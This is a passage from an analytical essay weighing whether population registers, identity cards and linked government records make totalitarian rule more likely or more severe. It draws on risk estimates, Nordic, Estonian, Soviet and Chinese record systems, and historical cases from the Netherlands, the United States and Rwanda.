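3. a 5 per cent chance that the attempt gains a decisive advantage over rivals and succeeds.

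The product is 0.31 per cent, which the article rounds to 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330. The last figure is low because a would-be ruler would have to solve hard technical problems, overcome fierce resistance and anticipate centuries of social change.

Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. If all three guesses are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result could be as low as 1 in 8,600 or as high as 1 in 12. The estimate has already changed by more than that. The psychologist David Althaus, responding to an earlier version in *David Althaus's Shortform*, quotes its estimate as about 1 in 30,000, which is about one-ninetieth of the present estimate. The second guess also looks low. With 92 autocracies in the world and a history of rulers who spent public money on trying to live longer, it would be surprising if entrenchment became possible and nobody tried it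 for a hundred years.

The third guess has a different problem in that it requires a decisive advantage over rivals. Clare himself describes how a totalitarian government in one large country could use surveillance and AI to control its own population indefinitely without conquering anyone, but his calculation appears to omit that path. Althaus considers a similar path and gives a higher estimate, perhaps more than 1 per cent, for a totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controlling a sizeable part of humanity's future. He doubts that other countries would reliably unite against such a regime, since autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s.

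The similarity between Caplan's half a per cent per century and Clare's 0.3 per cent is weak evidence that either is right, because each is one person's judgement and Clare had read Caplan. The figures also concern different events, one driven by world government and the other by AI. Clare's case rests on weapons and succession as well as surveillance, so his figure cannot be used to estimate the effect of linking and analysing records alone.

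### When a small probability is worth acting on

The standard way to compare a rare disaster with a common one is to multiply the size of each harm by its probability. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan assumes a life is worth $10 million, so exposing seven billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death has an expected cost of $70 billion. A book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk would be worth $70,000.

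Duration makes the effect much larger. In one invented case, a country of 50 million people has a 50 per cent chance of falling under a totalitarian regime for twenty years, or an expected 500 million person-years of totalitarian rule. In another, all eight billion people on Earth face a 0.3 per cent chance of such rule for a thousand years, or an expected 24 billion person-years. Although the second case is about 167 times less likely, it is 48 times worse by this measure.

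That conclusion depends heavily on the thousand years, about which nobody knows much. The method can also justify almost anything if the imagined harm is large enough, a complaint Salon's reviewer made about Etzioni. A chance of 1 in 330 is not small enough to make such reasoning absurd, but precautions have drawbacks, and some could bring about what they were meant to prevent. Caplan himself fears that exaggerated worry about other catastrophes will become the excuse for a world government, and so for totalitarianism, though he says he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

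Modest precautions are much easier to defend than drastic ones. A rule against joining two government databases without a court order does little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary, whereas a world authority with powers to prevent tyranny might be the most dangerous precaution of all. 80,000 Hours makes a point similar to Ginsburg's, that the estimate is low partly because Clare expects most of the world to resist any attempt at permanent rule, so it would have to rise if people took it as a reason not to resist.

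## Comparisons between countries with long-established registers

Denmark, Sweden and Estonia have some of the best-documented populations in the world. If detailed records made states repressive, these countries should also have some of the harshest governments, but they do not. They are the most persuasive evidence for the track-record argument. However, the Soviet Union and China also kept close records of their people, and used their registers to control where people could live. Political scientists have measured how much states know about their populations in at least two ways, but nobody appears to have tested whether either measure correlates with repression.

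### Nordic population registers

Sweden's population register began in the church. A law of 1686 made ministers keep lists of their parishioners, and in 1749 the state began collecting tables from the parishes. Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016), in *The Lay of the Land*, treat this as the first modern census of a populous country, although nobody went from door to door. The government kept the first tables secret because they showed how small Sweden's population was, which an enemy might have found useful. The church kept the register until 1991, when the tax authority took over.

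Sweden's register now holds each resident's name, identity number, address, birthplace, citizenship and marital status, with links to spouse, parents and children. The tax authority sends updates to other agencies, which all use the same identity number. Most entries are open to the public, so a stranger can usually get a person's address by asking. In 1973 Sweden passed the first national data protection law, which required anyone keeping a computer file on named people to have a licence from an inspectorate. European Union rules have since replaced that law.

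Denmark introduced its ten-digit number in 1968, when it combined municipal registers into a central one. The register holds much the same information as the Swedish one, plus whether someone belongs to the national church. Public authorities may look people up when their work requires it. Companies may obtain the address of a person they can already identify, and researchers may use linked files after the statistics office has removed the names and numbers. A data protection agency supervises all this. Danes must report a change of address within five days, but they don't need permission to move.

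These safeguards have sometimes failed. In 1986 the Swedish press revealed that sociologists had followed about 15,000 people born in 1953 by linking official files without telling them. The sociologists had to remove the identities from their file. In 2013 the press revealed that the police in Skåne, in southern Sweden, had an illegal list of more than 4,000 Roma, including small children. The state paid compensation to people on the list. Both corrections depended on a free press and on authorities independent of the government.

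The Nordic record is also short. The five countries introduced their identity numbers between 1947 and the late 1960s, which gives about 330 country-years without a dictatorship. By the method used for the counts of regimes, that is compatible with any rate up to about 0.9 dictatorships per country per century. The five countries are not independent tests, because they are neighbours that borrow one another's institutions. The period also excludes the German occupation, when a foreign power had access to Denmark's municipal registers.

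### Estonia's linked databases

Estonia built its system after regaining independence from the Soviet Union in 1991. Its population register holds the usual details and a personal code, while other agencies keep health, tax, property and police records in their own databases. X-Road, a data exchange system, has connected these databases since 2001. An official who needs a fact from another agency sends a query with the person's code, and that agency's server checks that the request is authorised. Both sides keep a signed log of the exchange. Estonian law discourages agencies from collecting the same fact twice, so they depend on these queries.

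For many of these databases, residents can log in to a state website and see which officials have looked at their records, though some police queries stay hidden. A data protection inspectorate investigates improper searches. This protects residents better than paper archives did, because a clerk who opened a folder out of curiosity usually left no trace.

X-Road does not merge the databases, so nobody can steal or search everything at once. But the separation depends on rules about who may request which data, and a government that controlled parliament and the courts could rewrite those rules without changing the software, and could stop showing people the logs. Estonia is therefore good evidence that a democracy can link its records and remain free for a quarter of a century, but not of how the same system would be used under another kind of government.

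### Compulsory identity cards in Western Europe

Belgians must carry an identity card from the age of 15. Germans must own a card or passport from 16, but need not carry it. The cards show little more than a name, photograph, date of birth and number, and the power they give officials depends on what officials can look up with them.

Some countries have deliberately limited the linking of government records. Portugal's constitution of 1976, written after nearly half a century of dictatorship, forbids giving citizens a single national number. West Germany's constitutional court halted a census in 1983 and ruled that people have a right to decide how others use their data. German municipalities keep the registers of residents, and the law restricts using an identity card's serial number to link files. A 2021 law weakened this restraint by letting many German agencies use the tax number as a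 common identifier.

The Globalist's *An ID Card for All Americans?* (2001), an opinion piece from the month after the September 11 attacks, goes further than Etzioni's claim that cards do not make a country totalitarian and argues that they increase privacy. It reasons that citizens whose government collects so much information demand strict laws and strong regulators, which also restrain private companies. It wrongly says that virtually every European country requires people to carry a card. Britain, Ireland and the Nordic countries had no such rule, and in France the card was voluntary.

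The causal claim is also doubtful. Portugal and Germany restricted the linking of records largely because they remembered dictatorship, and Sweden, which had no compulsory card, passed its data law before either of them. Spain is a more useful case because it kept the national identity document, created by Franco's government in 1944, after becoming a democracy in the late 1970s. The card didn't prevent the transition or bring the dictatorship back, which suggests that cards have little effect on whether dictatorships arise or how long they last.

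### The Soviet passport and China's household registration

The Soviet government introduced its internal passport in December 1932. According to The Globalist, it recorded the holder's name, date of birth, nationality, occupation, residence, marital status and children. "Nationality" meant ethnic group. The police stamped the passport with a residence permit, the *propiska*, which a person needed to live legally in a city and, in most cases, to work there.

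Most Soviet collective farmers received no internal passport until the 1970s, so The Globalist is mistaken that every Soviet citizen had one. The state controlled these farmers by withholding the passport, because they could not settle in a town without it and therefore needed the permission of local officials to leave.

China's household registration system, or *hukou*, worked in a similar way. Regulations issued in 1958 required a villager who wanted to move to a city to show proof of a job there, a school's letter of admission, or a permit from the city's registration office. The police kept the register, which classed each household as agricultural or non-agricultural, and children inherited the classification. City residents received grain rations, housing and jobs through their registration, so a villager who moved to a city without permission could struggle to get food. Since the 1980s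 the government has relaxed controls on movement, and hundreds of millions of people now live away from where they are registered, but many still have poorer access to local schools and welfare.

The Soviet and Chinese files contain much the same facts as the Danish register. The main difference is that Danes notify the authorities when they move, while Soviet and Chinese citizens needed permission. Officials who want to turn a notification system into a permission system need very little new data to do so, provided nobody can stop them.

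Neither regime began because of its register. The Bolsheviks had abolished the tsars' passport and had been in power for fifteen years when they introduced their own. The Chinese communists had governed for nine years before the 1958 rules. The registers did make both regimes harsher for the people who were tied to the land. They may also have helped the regimes last by keeping hungry peasants out of the capitals, but that is harder to show.

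The Chinese register located people by keeping them in one place, so it became much less informative when people later began to migrate. Jin (2022), in *Producing "Legibility"*, describes fieldwork at a police station in north-western China, where a newer system links data on buildings, residents, businesses and individual movements. With this system, the police can again see every resident and can also follow them when they move.

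Privacy laws do not neatly separate the two groups of countries. Jia (2024) points out in *Authoritarian Privacy* that China has enacted and enforced several information privacy laws while building a massive surveillance state. Danes and Estonians are protected because a court or regulator can rule against the government and expect it to obey, which a comparison of statutes would miss.

### An index of information capacity

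When comparing a few well-known countries, it is easy to pick the ones that suit the argument. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020), the published version of their 2016 paper, measures the information capacity of 85 states from 1789 onwards. Information capacity is a state's ability to collect and process reliable information about its population and territory. The *Information Capacity Dataset Codebook* (2019) from STANCE, the Lund University research programme that produced the data, lists the measure's five components.

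| Component | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Census | 30 points if drawn from a population register, 20 for a modern census that lists individuals, 10 for a simpler one; after ten years without a new census the score falls by a point a year |
| Statistical yearbook | 10 points, falling by one for each year without a yearbook |
| Civil register of births | Present or absent; parish registers count only if the church was part of the state |
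| Population register | Present or absent |
| Statistical agency | Counts from the year the state first set one up, even if it later closed |

The researchers did not simply add these up, since some are harder to achieve than others. They used item response theory, a method that examiners use to infer a pupil's ability from questions of varying difficulty. For a component that is either present or absent, the probability that a state has it is

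P = e^(λ(θ − β)) / (1 + e^(λ(θ − β))),

where θ is the state's unobserved information capacity, β is the difficulty of the component, and λ is how sharply the component separates strong states from weak ones. When θ equals β, the probability is one half. The computer finds the values that best fit the whole table of states and years, using a graded version of the formula for the components with several levels.

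Brambor and colleagues used their index to study how political change affects information capacity, not how capacity affects democracy. States that extended the vote to more people tended to have higher capacity, but states where political competition increased did not. Their earlier 2016 paper, which used only three components, compared capacity with income and regime type. Richer states scored higher throughout the period, and in the nineteenth century none of the states with the top score was a democracy. By 1950 most democracies scored fairly high. Sweden and Germany were both among the early leaders, but their political histories in the twentieth century were very different.

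The link with voting may exist because democracy leads governments to keep records. *Making Democracy Legible?* (Piccolino 2015), a study of Benin's electronic electoral roll, argues that competitive elections require a list of voters. The United States held its first census in 1790 to divide seats in Congress among the states. If democracies have good registers because they hold elections, the presence of those registers is weak evidence that registers are safe.

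The index has two further limitations for studying totalitarianism. It mostly covers countries that were already states before 1900, so Albania, Cambodia and North Korea, half of the six core totalitarian regimes, are missing. It also gives states higher scores for publishing statistics but does not count secret files. Stalin's government annulled the census of 1937, arrested the statisticians responsible and published very little for years afterwards. Because the index uses yearbooks as evidence of what a state knows, it will give such a state a lower score even while its police are collecting more information than ever.

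Land records have a longer history, and they do not correspond to repression either. D'Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson (2021) traced official land registers in 159 countries from the year 1000. China already had a comprehensive register in 1000, Sweden reformed its own in the 1530s, and North Korea still had none in 2015. War destroyed Cambodia's in the 1970s. A totalitarian government that has abolished private land has little need for a list of owners, but it may still keep other records. North Korea keeps files on its people and grades families by their supposed loyalty.

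### Errors in reported ages

A register can exist on paper but be useless in practice, so Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang used the ages reported to census takers as a sign of whether people actually deal with the state. People who need their exact age for school, voting or a pension tend to know it, while those who rarely meet an official often guess, and their guesses cluster on numbers ending in 0 or 5.

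Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, measured this clustering with the Myers index, which demographers have used since 1940. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Count how many people between 20 and 79 report an age ending in each digit from 0 to 9.
2. Repeat the count for ages 21 to 80, 22 to 81 and so on up to 29 to 88, and add the ten counts together. This stops the digits at the young end of the range from looking too common merely because fewer people survive to the older ages.
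3. Work out the percentage p_d of the total that falls on each digit d. With accurate ages, each should be close to 10 per cent.
4. Add up the distances from 10 and halve the sum: M = ½ Σ |p_d − 10|.

The result is 0 if there is no clustering and 90 if everyone reports an age ending in the same digit. Switzerland scored 0.15 in 2000 and France 0.3 in 2006. Sierra Leone scored 22 in 2004, which means at least 22 per cent of its people gave a wrong age. The true share could be higher because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

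Countries with higher birth registration had much less clustering (a correlation of −0.72), and the relationship was nearly as strong after Lee and Zhang controlled for income. They also found that a stronger state presence by this measure went with a lower risk of civil war. *Count me if you can*, a post on the historical politics blog Broadstreet, describes their later article in the *Journal of Politics* (2017). Using about 370 censuses from more than 120 countries, they found that accurate ages predicted better tax collection and more public goods.

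None of this concerns repression directly, but two of the extreme cases are some evidence against treating accurate records as a sign of gentle government. In the 2013 paper, the countries with the most surprisingly accurate ages for their incomes were China in 1982, six years after Mao's death, and Rwanda in 1991, three years before the genocide. Two cases prove little, and China's result may have another explanation. Demographers have long noticed that Han Chinese people know their birth years well because each year belongs to an animal of the zodiac.

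Other researchers have mostly used such measures to study what states deliver. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) relates them to the growth of taxation, and Nistotskaya and D'Arcy use land records to explain differences in infant and child mortality. The closest work on repression is Young's argument that leaders of strong states have less reason to repress their citizens. That argument concerns state strength in general, which also includes money, trained officials and secure borders, so it does not isolate the effect of record-keeping. No published study seems to have examined whether a rise in information capacity, or in the accuracy of reported ages, is followed by more repression or by a totalitarian regime.

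### Wealth, trust and the rule of law

Even if someone ran that study and found that well-documented countries were freer, the result could easily mislead, because wealth, trust and the rule of law probably help produce both good registers and stable democracy. Statisticians call such common causes confounders. The table below uses invented figures for 200 countries to show how a confounder can reverse a result.

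| | With registers | Repressive | Without registers | Repressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong courts | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Weak courts | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All countries | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 33 (33%) |

In this invented world, countries with registers have more repression than countries without them, whether the courts are strong or weak. Yet in the totals in the bottom row, the countries with registers look safer, because most of them have strong courts. A researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that registers protect people.

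Trust is harder to adjust for than income, because distrust makes the records less accurate. Broadstreet's post applies the Myers index to the Russian census of 1897 and finds more clustering in reported ages in districts with many religious minorities, although those minorities were more literate than the Orthodox majority. Many Muslim villagers feared that officials had come to baptise them and refused to cooperate, and in several provinces the government sent soldiers to complete the count. Being hard to count also harmed people in these districts, which received less relief in the famine of 1891–92.

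A repressive state may therefore have poor records because it is repressive. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that, beyond some threshold, making people more visible erodes the consent and trust on which the state's capacity depends. If that is right, comparisons will tend to show free countries with good data and unfree ones with bad data, even if every extra record makes abuse easier. AI may weaken this limit, since a government that can infer what it wants to know from phones and cameras depends less on people answering truthfully.

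Following one country through a change of government avoids part of the problem, because its wealth and habits change slowly. Spain's experience suggests that its identity card mattered less than who governed. But we can learn about severity from this kind of comparison only if a government that wants to misuse the register controls it at some point. No such government has controlled the Nordic or Estonian systems since their identity numbers came into use.

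### Scott on legibility

The political scientist James Scott gave the best-known explanation of why the same kind of record can be harmless in one country and disastrous in another. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he called a society legible when officials have simplified and standardised it enough to understand it from a distance, through fixed surnames, uniform measures, land maps and censuses. He illustrated the idea with scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Foresters who cared mainly about timber reduced forests to tables of expected yield, then replanted the forests in even rows of a single species to match the tables. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones suffered because the tables had left out the undergrowth, insects and soil life that kept the forest healthy.

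Scott thought the worst state-made disasters, such as Soviet collectivisation, needed four conditions together:

1. a legible society;
2. a "high modernist" ideology, meaning great confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines;
3. an authoritarian state willing to use force to carry out the design;
4. a civil society too weak to resist.

On this account, Denmark has the first condition and lacks at least the third and fourth. Scott would therefore predict its good record, but that record offers no assurance about a country that also has the other conditions. Legibility therefore has more to do with how severe totalitarianism becomes than with whether it begins.

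Sweden is an awkward case because serious harm occurred there despite a free press and elections. Between the 1930s and the 1970s it sterilised about 63,000 people, many of them under pressure, in a programme that parliament had approved and experts defended as modern social policy. Brambor and colleagues describe eugenics as the most extreme use of the knowledge that modern censuses made possible. Scott's second condition was plainly present, and the victims, often poor women or people in institutions, had little power to resist. A democracy can apparently meet his conditions for some of its people but not for the whole country.

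The officials Scott describes had to simplify people's lives before they could understand them, which took decades and gave villagers time to object or hide. AI can analyze the data that people already leave behind, without that simplification. A government could therefore meet Scott's first condition, legibility, quickly, perhaps before anyone noticed that it already met the other three.

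## Case histories in which official records served persecution

In May 1940 Germany conquered the Netherlands, a settled democracy, in five days and took control of one of the most complete population registers in Europe. About three-quarters of the country's Jews died during the occupation, a far higher share than in Belgium or France. Few historians doubt that the register made the persecution easier, but they disagree about how much.

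### The Dutch register under German occupation

Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident, which commonly recorded the person's religion. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the national statistics office, described a new system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and help with local administration and social research. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a survey of how governments have misused population data, quotes him.

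The Dutch government fled abroad during the invasion and left senior civil servants in charge, with instructions to cooperate with the occupiers in the interests of the population. Jacob Lentz, who ran the national inspectorate of population registers, stayed in his post. In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Austrian Nazi whom Hitler had put in charge of the country, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register* gives a total of 160,820 registrations, of which 140,552 were for people the Nazis classed as full Jews. The process went as follows:

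1. Each person filled in a form about their own religion and that of their grandparents.
2. Municipal clerks compared the form with the population register and put a tab marked "J" on the person's card.
3. Lentz's office in The Hague collected the forms and made two copies of a card catalogue of Jews.
4. One copy went to the German agency that selected people for deportation.

The catalogue took months to make, even though the Jewish Council, a body the Germans had set up to pass on their orders, had to supply 25 typists. The German security police would not wait for it and demanded lists directly from the municipalities, province by province. Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map of where the city's Jews lived. Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German site for history teachers, dates the map to May 1941. Trains to the death camps started in July 1942. According to the Arolsen Archives, which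 hold records on victims of Nazi persecution, the Jewish Council saw the names of those summoned only a day before they had to report, and could temporarily delete some of them.

Almost all the Jews ordered to register did so. Tammes (2017), in *Surviving the Holocaust*, explains that they could hardly have foreseen what would follow and had little reason to refuse when the municipality already had their religion on file. He used a surviving list of about 77,000 Amsterdam Jews, which gives their addresses, occupations and other details. Nearly 92 per cent of them belonged to a Jewish congregation, so the old entry for religion would have identified roughly that share. The new forms supplied the rest, mostly people who had left the faith. A partial record can help officials compile a full one, because people who know that a clerk can check some of their answers are less likely to lie about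 the others.

Lentz also designed an identity card. Dutch ministers had rejected a compulsory card shortly before the invasion, but under the occupation everyone aged 15 or over had to have one. According to Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*, people had to carry it at all times from January 1942. The card had a photograph, a fingerprint and, according to notes at Kenyon College, three watermarks. Jews' cards also had a large "J". Jewish Cultural Quarter's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* describes the Dutch card as harder to forge than those of any other occupied country. A policeman who doubted a card could check it against a central registry.

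Destroying a register protects people only if it happens early and nobody has made copies. On the night of 27 March 1943 a resistance group around the artist Willem Arondéus attacked the Amsterdam population registry and set it on fire. TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* says the damage was less than the group had hoped, and that the Germans executed twelve people for taking part. Most of the cards survived. The attack came eight months after the deportations began, and the Germans already had their own catalogue of Jews. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the duplicate identity records, but by then the Germans had carried out nearly all of their deportations of Jews.

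### The Netherlands compared with Belgium and France

The historians Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, an article for the Anne Frank House, compare the three countries.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in 1940 | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Killed | about 104,000 | over 25,000 | about 80,000 |
| Share killed | 74% | 38% | 25% |
| Deportees whom the country's own police arrested | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 3 |
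| Occupation | Civilian, with strong SS influence | Military | Military in the north; a French government at Vichy |

If Jews in the Netherlands had died at the same rate as Jews in Belgium, about 51,000 more would have survived. It is unclear how much of that difference was due to the register.

According to Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, the Dutch historian Hans Blom thought the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy was decisive in the low survival rate of Jews in the Netherlands, above all its nearly complete registration and its hard-to-forge identity cards. Blom also considered the fanaticism of the occupiers, the lack of forests and friendly borders, and the deference of the Dutch to authority.

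Griffioen and Zeller put more weight on how the Germans organised the deportations. The German police had almost sole control of them in the Netherlands, which they never had in France. After Amsterdam went on strike in February 1941 against a violent round-up of Jews, the German police avoided open force and relied on deception. They issued tens of thousands of exemptions and withdrew them one by one. They left Jewish labour camps alone until October 1942, then took the men in them and their families, more than 12,000 people, almost at once. In Belgium the police used violent raids from the start, which frightened the remaining Jews into hiding. More than 90 per cent of Belgium's Jews were immigrants, and many of them had fled persecution before. Dutch networks for hiding people developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when most of the Jews had gone.

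French police made most of the arrests in France, yet three-quarters of the country's Jews survived, so help from local police cannot by itself explain why survival rates differed between countries. The Vichy government stopped large-scale arrests in October 1942, after protests from the churches and pressure from the United States.

The other two countries, Belgium and France, also had lists. Belgium's population registers had no entry for religion, but the Germans made Jews register there too. In July 1942 the Paris police set out with about 27,000 cards from a file of foreign Jews but arrested only about 13,000 people, partly because some policemen had leaked the plan. National totals from three countries are too few to show which of at least five explanations matters most.

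### Survival within the Netherlands

Croes and Tammes compared the survival rates of Jews in 306 Dutch municipalities. They took the lists of Jews that municipalities had compiled for the Germans and matched the names by computer to a book commemorating the dead. By province, the survival rate ranged from 20 per cent in Drenthe to 51 per cent in Utrecht and 56 per cent in Zeeland, where few Jews lived. Among towns with several hundred Jews or more, 12 per cent survived in Winschoten and 52 per cent in Enschede.

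The authorities had registered Jews in the same way throughout the Netherlands, so registration does not explain why survival differed between Dutch towns. But it could have lowered survival in every town. Croes's conclusion that registration cannot be the reason why so few survived in the country as a whole therefore does not follow from this uniformity.

The study is much better evidence about what affected whether people survived once they were on a list. In the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jews, fewer survived where more of the local police were pro-German and where Protestants and Catholics mixed less. More survived where there were more Catholics, and where more Jews had converted and so had Christian friends. Pro-German mayors made no measurable difference.

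Croes thinks historians have neglected the hunt for Jews in hiding. He estimates that at least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands and that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium, where about as many hid, at most 8,240 were caught. A gang of 54 Dutch Nazis under Wim Henneicke caught about 8,370 Jews in Amsterdam for bounties, though not all of these had been in hiding. In Utrecht, a loosely supervised squad of Dutch detectives started late and let many people go, sometimes for money. Griffioen and Zeller think the figure of 12,000 is too high because it includes people arrested for offences such as breaking the curfew. They estimate that about a third of the Jews in hiding were caught.

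On either figure, most of the deaths did not result from the hunt for Jews in hiding. The Germans deported about 107,000 Jews from the Netherlands, so about nine in ten of them had not been caught in hiding. The police mainly needed a name and a current address to summon or collect those people, and the register provided both. The identity card also helped the police find people in hiding, because anyone who went out risked having to show it.

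Jews in hiding depended heavily on their neighbours. *For Some Dutch Jews, Limburg Province Was Refuge* in The Forward says that the police caught only about 10 per cent of those hiding in Limburg, a third of Amsterdam's rate. A historian interviewed for JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014) thinks this was partly because everyone in a tight-knit village would know who had betrayed a Jew. Braun, in *Protectors of Pluralism*, argues that local religious minorities were the most likely to rescue Jews, because their members were committed, kept to themselves and knew what it was to depend on tolerance. In Almelo, where Catholics were a minority, 43 per cent of Jews survived, compared with 34 per cent in neighbouring Borne, where Catholics were the majority. Only 95 Jews lived in Borne, so the difference could be chance.

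The case that the register contributed to Jewish deaths rests mainly on how it worked, step by step, and much less on any comparison that isolates its effect. Seltzer and Anderson compare Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere with Dutch Jews. The refugees died at a lower rate, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that they avoided registration. But about 14,500 German Jews did register, and Croes and Tammes found that outside Amsterdam, German Jews survived no more often than Dutch Jews. In Amsterdam German Jews did better, possibly because some of them held posts on the Jewish Council and could delay deportations.

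### Denmark's empty addresses

Danish municipalities had also kept population registers since the 1920s, but almost all of Denmark's roughly 7,500 Jews survived. The Danish government stayed in office under the occupation until August 1943, passed no anti-Jewish laws and never made Jews register. After it resigned, the German police seized lists of members and addresses from the Jewish community's offices. On the night of 1 October they went to those addresses and found most of the homes empty, because a German diplomat, Georg Duckwitz, had leaked the date of the raid to Danish politicians. They caught fewer than 300 people that night. Over the next few weeks more than 7,000 escaped by boat to Sweden. The Germans deported about 470 in all, of whom about 50 died.

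Accurate records are not enough for persecution to succeed. The German police in Denmark had names and addresses, as their colleagues in the Netherlands did from the register, but they lacked surprise and a cooperative local administration, and the Jews they were hunting had somewhere to flee.

Denmark is still a poor test of how much lists matter. Sweden is only a few kilometres from Copenhagen, Germany was losing the war by late 1943, and several German officials in Denmark had little enthusiasm for the operation. Norway also borders Sweden, yet more than a third of its Jews died. Its collaborating government made Jews fill in questionnaires and stamped their papers with a "J" in early 1942, several months before the arrests. But it also used its own police to make the arrests, so the effect of the lists cannot be separated from that of the government.

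### Germany's censuses and punch cards

German statisticians processed their censuses with Hollerith machines, named after their American inventor, Herman Hollerith. A clerk punched holes in a card to represent one person's answers, and a machine sorted and counted the cards. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* shows a board from the German census office in 1933, with instructions for clerks to use the number 3 for Jews. The 1939 census also recorded "race", using the definition in the Nuremberg race laws of 1935.

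*Locating the victim* (Luebke and Milton, 1994) surveyed the connections between census-taking, tabulating machines and persecution in Nazi Germany. *The Nazi Census*, a more polemical book by Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth, appeared in German in 1984, soon after West Germany's constitutional court stopped a census. It presents the history of German statistics as a warning about data collection in general. The historian Jane Caplan called it a powerful case, but predicted that not everyone would accept its message about "the inherently dehumanizing effects of the statistical process".

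Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) brought the subject to a mass audience. Black argued that punch-card machines helped the Nazis identify and round up Jews faster than they otherwise could have, and he blamed IBM, the American company that supplied the machines. The statistics magazine *Significance* notes that IBM had owned 90 per cent of its German subsidiary, Dehomag, since 1922.

The corporate history is well documented, but the claim that punched cards were used to find people is much weaker. *Locating the victims* (Kistermann, 1997), an engineer's reply to Luebke and Milton, had already argued for the "nonrole" of punched cards. The museum also rejects the claim, saying that the government could use the machines to learn how many Jews lived in a city, but that the killers found individuals through paper records and local knowledge. The records included membership lists of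 Jewish communities, tax and police files, and church registers, which exposed converts. Neighbours' denunciations exposed many other victims. The concentration camp headquarters began using Hollerith machines in 1942 to manage prisoners' labour, for example to find out which camps had tailors.

Where the victims lived supports the museum's view. About 4.5 million of the six million lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, where punch-card machines were scarce and many Jews lived in mostly Jewish communities. Even if punch cards had been decisive everywhere else, they could have affected only about a quarter of the deaths.

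Record-keeping still mattered in Germany. In 1933 the new regime required government employees to prove their "Aryan" descent, and the proof was often a grandparent's entry in a parish register of baptisms. The churches had made those entries in the previous century, not knowing that they would one day be used to dismiss people from their jobs. Ordinary lists like these, which clerks looked up by hand, were more damaging than the records from the counting machines in the IBM dispute.

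### The American census and Japanese Americans

In early 1942 the United States began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast to camps inland. The Census Bureau had promised to keep individual answers to the 1940 census confidential. Two days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, it published the first of several special reports on Japanese Americans. In January 1942 it gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small districts, and later supplied maps showing how many lived on each city block. In February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior statisticians, to San Francisco to help the army with the removal.

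The counts named no one, so the bureau could maintain that it had kept its promise of confidentiality. Seltzer and Anderson answer that soldiers can use a count for a single block to work out which doors to knock on, and that there is now general agreement that the bureau violated the spirit of the law. They also found that the bureau's director, J. C. Capt, had offered to help check confidential records of individuals before Congress made that legal by suspending the promise in the Second War Powers Act of March 1942.

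In 2001 researchers had no firm evidence that the US Census Bureau had ever handed over names, but in 2007 they published documents proving that it had. In August 1943, after a reported threat against President Roosevelt, the Treasury secretary asked for the names of people of Japanese ancestry living in and around Washington, DC, and the bureau sent 79 of them about a week later. The release showed that the bureau could find individuals by ancestry within days, though it played no part in the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, which the army had completed in 1942.

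Hawaii shows how much depended on the decision to use the data. The 1940 census also covered Hawaii, where more than a third of the population was of Japanese descent. Although the attack on Pearl Harbor had happened there, the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of these people because the islands' economy could not do without their labour.

The United States kept its elections and independent courts throughout, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans. Function creep of this kind is therefore a danger even without a change of regime, because a frightened democracy can set aside its rules for a few years. Seltzer and Anderson observe that confidentiality laws appear to work well in normal times but tend to fail in a crisis.

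### The ethnic entry on Rwandan identity cards

Rwanda's population register began as a tool of Belgian colonial rule. "Hutu" and "Tutsi" had been fairly loose categories until the Belgians used registration in the 1930s to fix each person's group. They favoured the Tutsi because of a racial theory, then switched their support to the Hutu in 1959. The register and its identity cards remained in use under both policies and after independence in 1962. According to Seltzer and Anderson, local offices sent the capital monthly lists of births, deaths, marriages and moves, and annual lists of the whole population, all classified by ethnicity.

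Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists and the people they recruited killed at least half a million people, mostly Tutsi. Militias at roadblocks demanded identity cards and usually killed people whose cards identified them as Tutsi. Under a 1993 peace agreement, a transitional government was to remove ethnicity from official documents, but it had not taken office when the killing began.

Seltzer and Anderson conclude that the organisers used the register to plan and carry out the killings, but note that nobody had yet established its role in detail. In villages, the killers often needed no documents because they had lived beside their victims for years. Identity cards mattered more on the roads, where people fleeing met strangers. Removing the ethnic entry from the cards would have saved some of those who fled. But militiamen also killed people who had no card or merely looked Tutsi,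 so removing it might also have led to the deaths of people who survived because their cards identified them as Hutu.

### The pattern in *The Dark Side of Numbers*

Seltzer and Anderson list ten cases in which population data contributed to a major abuse, or in which statisticians tried to extend their data when such misuse was very likely. Six of the cases are from the Holocaust. Seltzer and Anderson also distinguish four kinds of help that statistical systems gave.

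| Kind of help | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for countries, provinces or large cities | Propaganda and broad planning | Stalin's government using the 1937 census to judge its policies, including forced migration |
| Totals for very small areas | Operations on the ground | Block maps of Japanese Americans |
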